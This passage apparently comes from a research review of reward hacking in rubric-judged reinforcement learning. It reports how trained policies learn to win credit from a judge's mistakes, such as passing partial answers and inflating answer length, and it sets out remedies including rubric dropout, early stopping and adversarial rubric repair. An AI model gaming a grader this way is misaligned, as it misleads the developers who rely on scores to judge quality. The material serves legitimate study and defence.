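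On untrained responses, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and the strong judge agreed on 92% of both. The panel isn't ground truth, since its members reached a macro-F1 of 79 to 81 out of 100 on answers labelled by medical and science experts. On those answers, the strong judge scored 80 in both fields, and the weak judge scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science, so the gap between the judges looks smaller when experts provide the reference.

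### When the policy learns the judge's mistakes

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share, by weight, of the criteria the training judge had just begun to accept that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

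A judge that makes few mistakes overall can still be wrong about most of the new credit it gives during training, because training reinforces whatever earns the reward. On medical responses written before training, only 10% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts were passes that the panel rejected. Part of the later rise in the mistaken share of new credit may simply be due to real improvements running out, which would raise that share even if mistakes were no more common than before.

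HealthBench scores are separate evidence that the policy trained with the weak judge got worse. Its score rose from 21.4 to 29.3 by step 200, then fell to 27.7 by step 450. With the strong judge, the score reached 31.9 and stayed close to that. For larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters trained with the weak judge in medicine, the share of wrong new credit also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

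Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. In 33% of cases, the judge accepted a criterion with several parts when the response satisfied only some of them. In 21%, it checked only that the response was on the right topic, and in 18% it inferred a claim the response never made. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the types of mistake occurred in nearly the same proportions.

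The judges' most common mistake was accepting partial answers, even though the grading instructions told them to accept a criterion only if every part held. This matters for methods that ask a judge for one verdict on several conditions, as ProRubric does. A developer could instead have the judge check each part separately and have a program combine the verdicts, but wrong rejections would then accumulate, as they do under the all-or-nothing reward.

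Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a way to decide when to stop training without using the panel. They sample ten responses to each prompt from the policy with the rubric shown, then compute each response's probability under the policy with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to answer without the rubric the way it does with it. In all four runs, this measure had correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's scores and reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The weak judge's reward did not show when to stop, because it kept rising almost to the end.

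### How one wrong verdict passes through structure

Rules that link criteria also spread a judge's mistakes from one criterion to others. Suppose a rubric for the residents' newsletter has five equally weighted criteria. The note must name the article's most serious risk, explain it, say who is exposed, say what to do about it, and use only lowercase letters. The second, third and fourth criteria depend on the note naming the right risk.

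If the judge wrongly fails the prerequisite in an otherwise perfect note, the note loses

(1 + d(1 − λ)) / m

where m is the number of criteria, d is the number that depend on the prerequisite, and λ is the share of credit that these keep when it fails. The average corresponds to λ = 1 and a hard gate to λ = 0. With m = 5 and d = 3, the mistake costs 0.2 under the average, 0.5 under a soft discount with λ = 0.5, and 0.8 under the gate.

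The table compares three notes. Note P is perfect. Note M names the right risk, says who is exposed and is in lowercase, but has no explanation or advice. Note W names the wrong risk but satisfies every other criterion.

| Note and verdict on the prerequisite | Average | Soft discount | Hard gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, correctly passed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| P, wrongly failed | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
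| M, correctly passed | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| W, correctly failed | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| W, wrongly passed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

After the mistake about P, the average still ranks P above M, while the soft discount and the gate rank M above P. But the average ranks W above M even when every verdict is right, although W would mislead the residents.

The error rates determine which problem matters more. Suppose the judge rejects 10% of satisfied prerequisites and accepts 30% of failed ones, its errors are independent, and it makes no mistakes on the other criteria. The next table shows how often each rule ranks a pair of notes correctly.

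| Correct ranking | Average | Soft discount | Hard gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| P above M | 100% | 91% | 90% |
| M above W | 0% | 63% | 63% |

With these error rates, the structured rules do more good than harm if the policy often writes notes like W. The calculation assumes random errors, though, and a policy in training can learn which wrong notes the judge accepts. If the judge came to accept 90% of these notes, M would rank above W only 9% of the time, and the structured rules would still misrank P and M as often as before. Prerequisites that the judge wrongly marked as failed probably contributed to the hard gate's poor results in the GEAR experiments.

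### Relying less on the judge

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Precision over Diversity*, used human labels for 200 instructions to measure how often judges miss violations. When Qwen3-32B judged all the soft constraints in an instruction together, it caught 21% of the responses that broke them. When it judged them one at a time, it caught 55%. For hard constraints, a program caught 81% of the responses that broke them.

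They then trained models with an all-or-nothing reward on hard constraints alone, soft constraints alone, or a mixture. They measured the results on five benchmarks: IFEval, IFBench, CFBench, FollowBench and Multi-IF, which tests conversations in eight languages. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 51.6 before training, 57.9 after training on hard constraints, 55.2 on soft ones and 57.3 on the mixture. All four models scored higher after training on hard constraints than on soft ones, but two scored slightly higher still with the mixture, so the results don't show that judged constraints always do harm.

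In a second test, Zeng and colleagues isolated the effect of false passes by randomly replacing some rewards with 1 during training on hard constraints, whatever the response had earned. Performance held up with as many as 10% of rewards replaced, but declined at higher rates. GRPO can probably tolerate a few random mistakes because most comparisons within a group stay correct. This reasoning doesn't extend to mistakes that a policy can learn to trigger repeatedly.

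After a short pilot run, the method removes from the training data any instructions on which no response earned a reward, treating them as practically unsatisfiable. It then allows at most one judged constraint per instruction. Qwen2.5-7B's average reached 64.8, which is 13.2 points above the untrained model and 7.5 above training on the unfiltered mixture. For the 32-billion-parameter version, the average rose from 62.0 to 70.6, and each training step took 8.2 minutes instead of 19.6.

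Most of the gain over the mixture came from the filter, which added 5.5 points, while the limit on judged constraints added 2.1. An instruction that never earns a reward produces only ties, so discarding it mainly frees training time for the others, although Zeng and colleagues describe the filter as a way to make the reward more precise. The filter may also discard difficult instructions that a better policy could satisfy later.

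### Dropping criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much per token, both scored the models' responses to prompts outside the training set. The researchers tracked the gap between the two judges' scores.

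For the largest model in medicine, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. In science, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. A judge that is always too strict or too lenient by the same amount would shift its whole curve, but wouldn't make one curve fall while the other rises.

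Their remedy removes a random share of the criteria from the reward at each step. All responses to a prompt face the same remaining criteria, because otherwise GRPO would compare scores from different rubrics. If each criterion drops out independently with probability f, a response's expected advantage, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, is only scaled by 1 − f. Its variance becomes

f(1 − f) × the sum of wₖ²δₖ²

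where wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and δₖ is the response's verdict on it minus the group's average verdict. An advantage that depends on one heavy criterion therefore becomes noisy, while one spread over many criteria stays fairly steady. This should slow a shortcut that exploits a single criterion. By the same formula, it should also slow honest progress on a single essential criterion.

The table shows the stronger judge's score, in percent, averaged over steps 400 to 600.

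| Model | Criteria dropped | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | None | 28.2 | 50.4 |
| 8B | About 30% | 29.2 | 56.8 |
| 8B | About 50% | 30.1 | 57.4 |
| 4B | None | 23.2 | 41.6 |
| 4B | About 30% | 23.9 | 47.0 |
| 4B | About 50% | 26.2 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | None | 16.3 | 34.4 |
| 1.7B | About 30% | 18.0 | 36.8 |
| 1.7B | About 50% | 16.3 | 37.8 |

Dropping half the criteria also reduced overclaiming, the share of criteria that the training judge accepts and the stronger judge rejects. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it fell from 40.4% to 37.2% in medicine and from 37.3% to 29.5% in science.

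Nearly all of these results come from single runs. In the one setting that was repeated, with half the criteria dropped, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 26.2 in medicine in one run and 23.1 in the other. Ordinary training scored 23.2, so only one of the two runs showed a gain. The largest model's gains in science are much larger than this difference between runs.

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. In science, the largest model peaked at 67.5 without dropout, so stopping there would have produced a better model than training longer with dropout did. Dropout is most useful to a developer who can't tell when the peak has passed.

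Rubrics often state one requirement several times, which weakens criterion dropout. If two criteria are near-copies and each is independently dropped half the time, both are dropped together only a quarter of the time. Dropping similar criteria as a block raised the stronger judge's score by another 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8-point gain comes from the setting that was run twice, and it is measured against the weaker of the two ordinary dropout runs. Averaging both runs of each kind reduces it to about 0.9 points.

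### A strong judge with an incomplete rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues found that a strong judge doesn't prevent hacking when the rubric is incomplete. They took the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B and compared its answers with the untrained model's on 500 prompts. With the rubric, a panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the panel preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Excluding ties, removing the rubric switched the panel's preference from the trained policy to the untrained model on 70% of prompts.

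Without the rubric, the panel also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The panel's instructions for these ratings may explain part of the reversal. They required separate ratings of conciseness and relevance, and a lower score for a long list with several errors than for a shorter, fully accurate answer. A judge without the rubric therefore still had its own short list of criteria, which favoured brief answers.

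The judge's quality still mattered. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31.

### Missing criteria or summed criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics list what an answer should contain but few of the ways it can go wrong. They classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting feature. Only 8.6% went to criteria that reward the absence of errors or unwanted material. During training, the share of presence criteria that answers satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria they satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

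Answers that satisfied more presence criteria tended to contain more false claims, but not a higher proportion of them. This suggests that they contained more false claims mainly because they made more claims overall. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the same reversal to adding up the criteria, since grouping them without rewording recovered part of the lost appropriateness.

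Mahmoud and colleagues trained every policy on a weighted sum, so their runs show that better judging isn't enough, but can't separate the effect of a missing criterion from the effect of summing. The grouping controls show that the way criteria are combined matters, but they can't show that the list is complete, and none of the rewards in them brought appropriateness back to the untrained level.

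The grouping experiments also had judging errors. A judge from the same model family as the training judge passed answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed on about a quarter of the physicians' criteria before training and nearly half afterwards.

The version of ProRubric with one extra fixed criterion comes closest to testing both explanations together. Grouping and the extra criterion each recovered some appropriateness, and combining them recovered more, which suggests that both explanations are partly right.

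### Why unlisted qualities can fall

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a general argument for why optimising an incomplete list does harm. In its model, a person values L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, and a machine optimises a proxy that increases with only some of the attributes.

Their first theorem states that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every unlisted attribute is at its minimum there. If one were above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a listed attribute, which would raise the proxy.

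A minimum can be harmless, so a second theorem gives two conditions under which the outcome is bad. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, which diminishing returns can ensure. The second is that at least one unlisted attribute can fall far enough. Under these conditions, optimising any fixed incomplete proxy eventually takes the person's utility below any chosen level.

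Suppose an answer has 400 words to divide between facts on the rubric (x words) and advice suited to the patient (y words), which the rubric doesn't mention. If the patient's benefit is √x + √y, then 100 words of listed facts and 300 of advice give a benefit of 27.3. As words move from advice to listed facts, the rubric score keeps rising, but the benefit peaks at 28.3 with an even split and falls to 20 when no advice is left.

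The argument depends on the attributes competing for a limited resource. The answers in the medical runs almost tripled in length, so that resource was not words, though it may have been the reader's attention. Conciseness, which competes directly with listing more facts, fell by 2.91 points, while safety fell by only 0.15. The theorems also describe optimisation in the limit, and a training run may stop while the answers are still improving.

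The result covers only proxies that leave attributes out. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, cite a review by Neth for this objection and study proxies that are wrong in other ways. They prove that when no state of the world is perfect, unlimited optimisation can reach the worst state even if the proxy misjudges only one. In one of their examples, a proxy scores three of a railway junction's four settings correctly but gives the highest score to the fourth, which makes two trains collide. The theorem shows that such a proxy exists, but not that training would produce it. For a judge, it means that high average accuracy offers little protection if the mistakes fall on the responses that score highest.

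Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies: holding the unlisted attributes constant, or regularly updating the proxy to cover what matters most at that point. GRPO's penalty for drifting from the original model is a rough version of the first. Rubric Dropout changes the reward at every step, but it uses only criteria already on the list, so it can't add a missing one.

### Searching for gaps before training

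Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, try to find the missing criteria before training begins. Their method, RubricArmor, starts with a rubric that a language model writes from the prompt, and improves it in rounds:

1. An attacker model writes a response that should pass every criterion but has a serious defect.
2. A judge checks that the response really earns full marks, and a second judge confirms the defect.
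3. A repair model rewrites the rubric to catch the defect.
4. The method keeps the new rubric if the bad response no longer earns full marks and a reviewer model finds that the valid criteria are intact.

The process ends after seven rounds, or after three consecutive rounds without a change. In one example, a response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric covered only the capital, and the repaired one also covers the continent.

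Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of responses in which one was known to be better. Averaged over nine test sets, rubrics written directly from the prompt picked the better response 70.1% of the time, the best competing method 74.0%, and RubricArmor 77.1%. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects without writing a response, so the concrete bad answers were important. The number of criteria hardly changed (on one benchmark it rose from 4.4 to 4.7 per rubric), which suggests most repairs sharpened existing criteria.

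RubricArmor, which repairs defects in rubrics, was tested by training three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters on 2,000 prompts with each kind of rubric. It gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, but often by a small margin. For Qwen2.5-7B, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for answer length, rose from 28.9% to 33.6%, compared with 32.4% for the best alternative. The lead held when the benchmarks controlled for length and style, which is indirect evidence of less hacking. Unlike Rubric Dropout, RubricArmor did not track a stronger judge's scores during training, so the results don't show whether the policy found other gaps. Mistakes by the judge that confirms defects can also end up in the repaired rubric.

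Even after a rubric is repaired, a response can still make up for failing the new criterion by meeting the others. RubricArmor weights all criteria equally and accepts a repair as soon as the bad response scores below full marks. With five criteria, a response that fails only the new one scores 0.8, so it outranks a response that meets the new one but fails two minor ones and scores 0.6.
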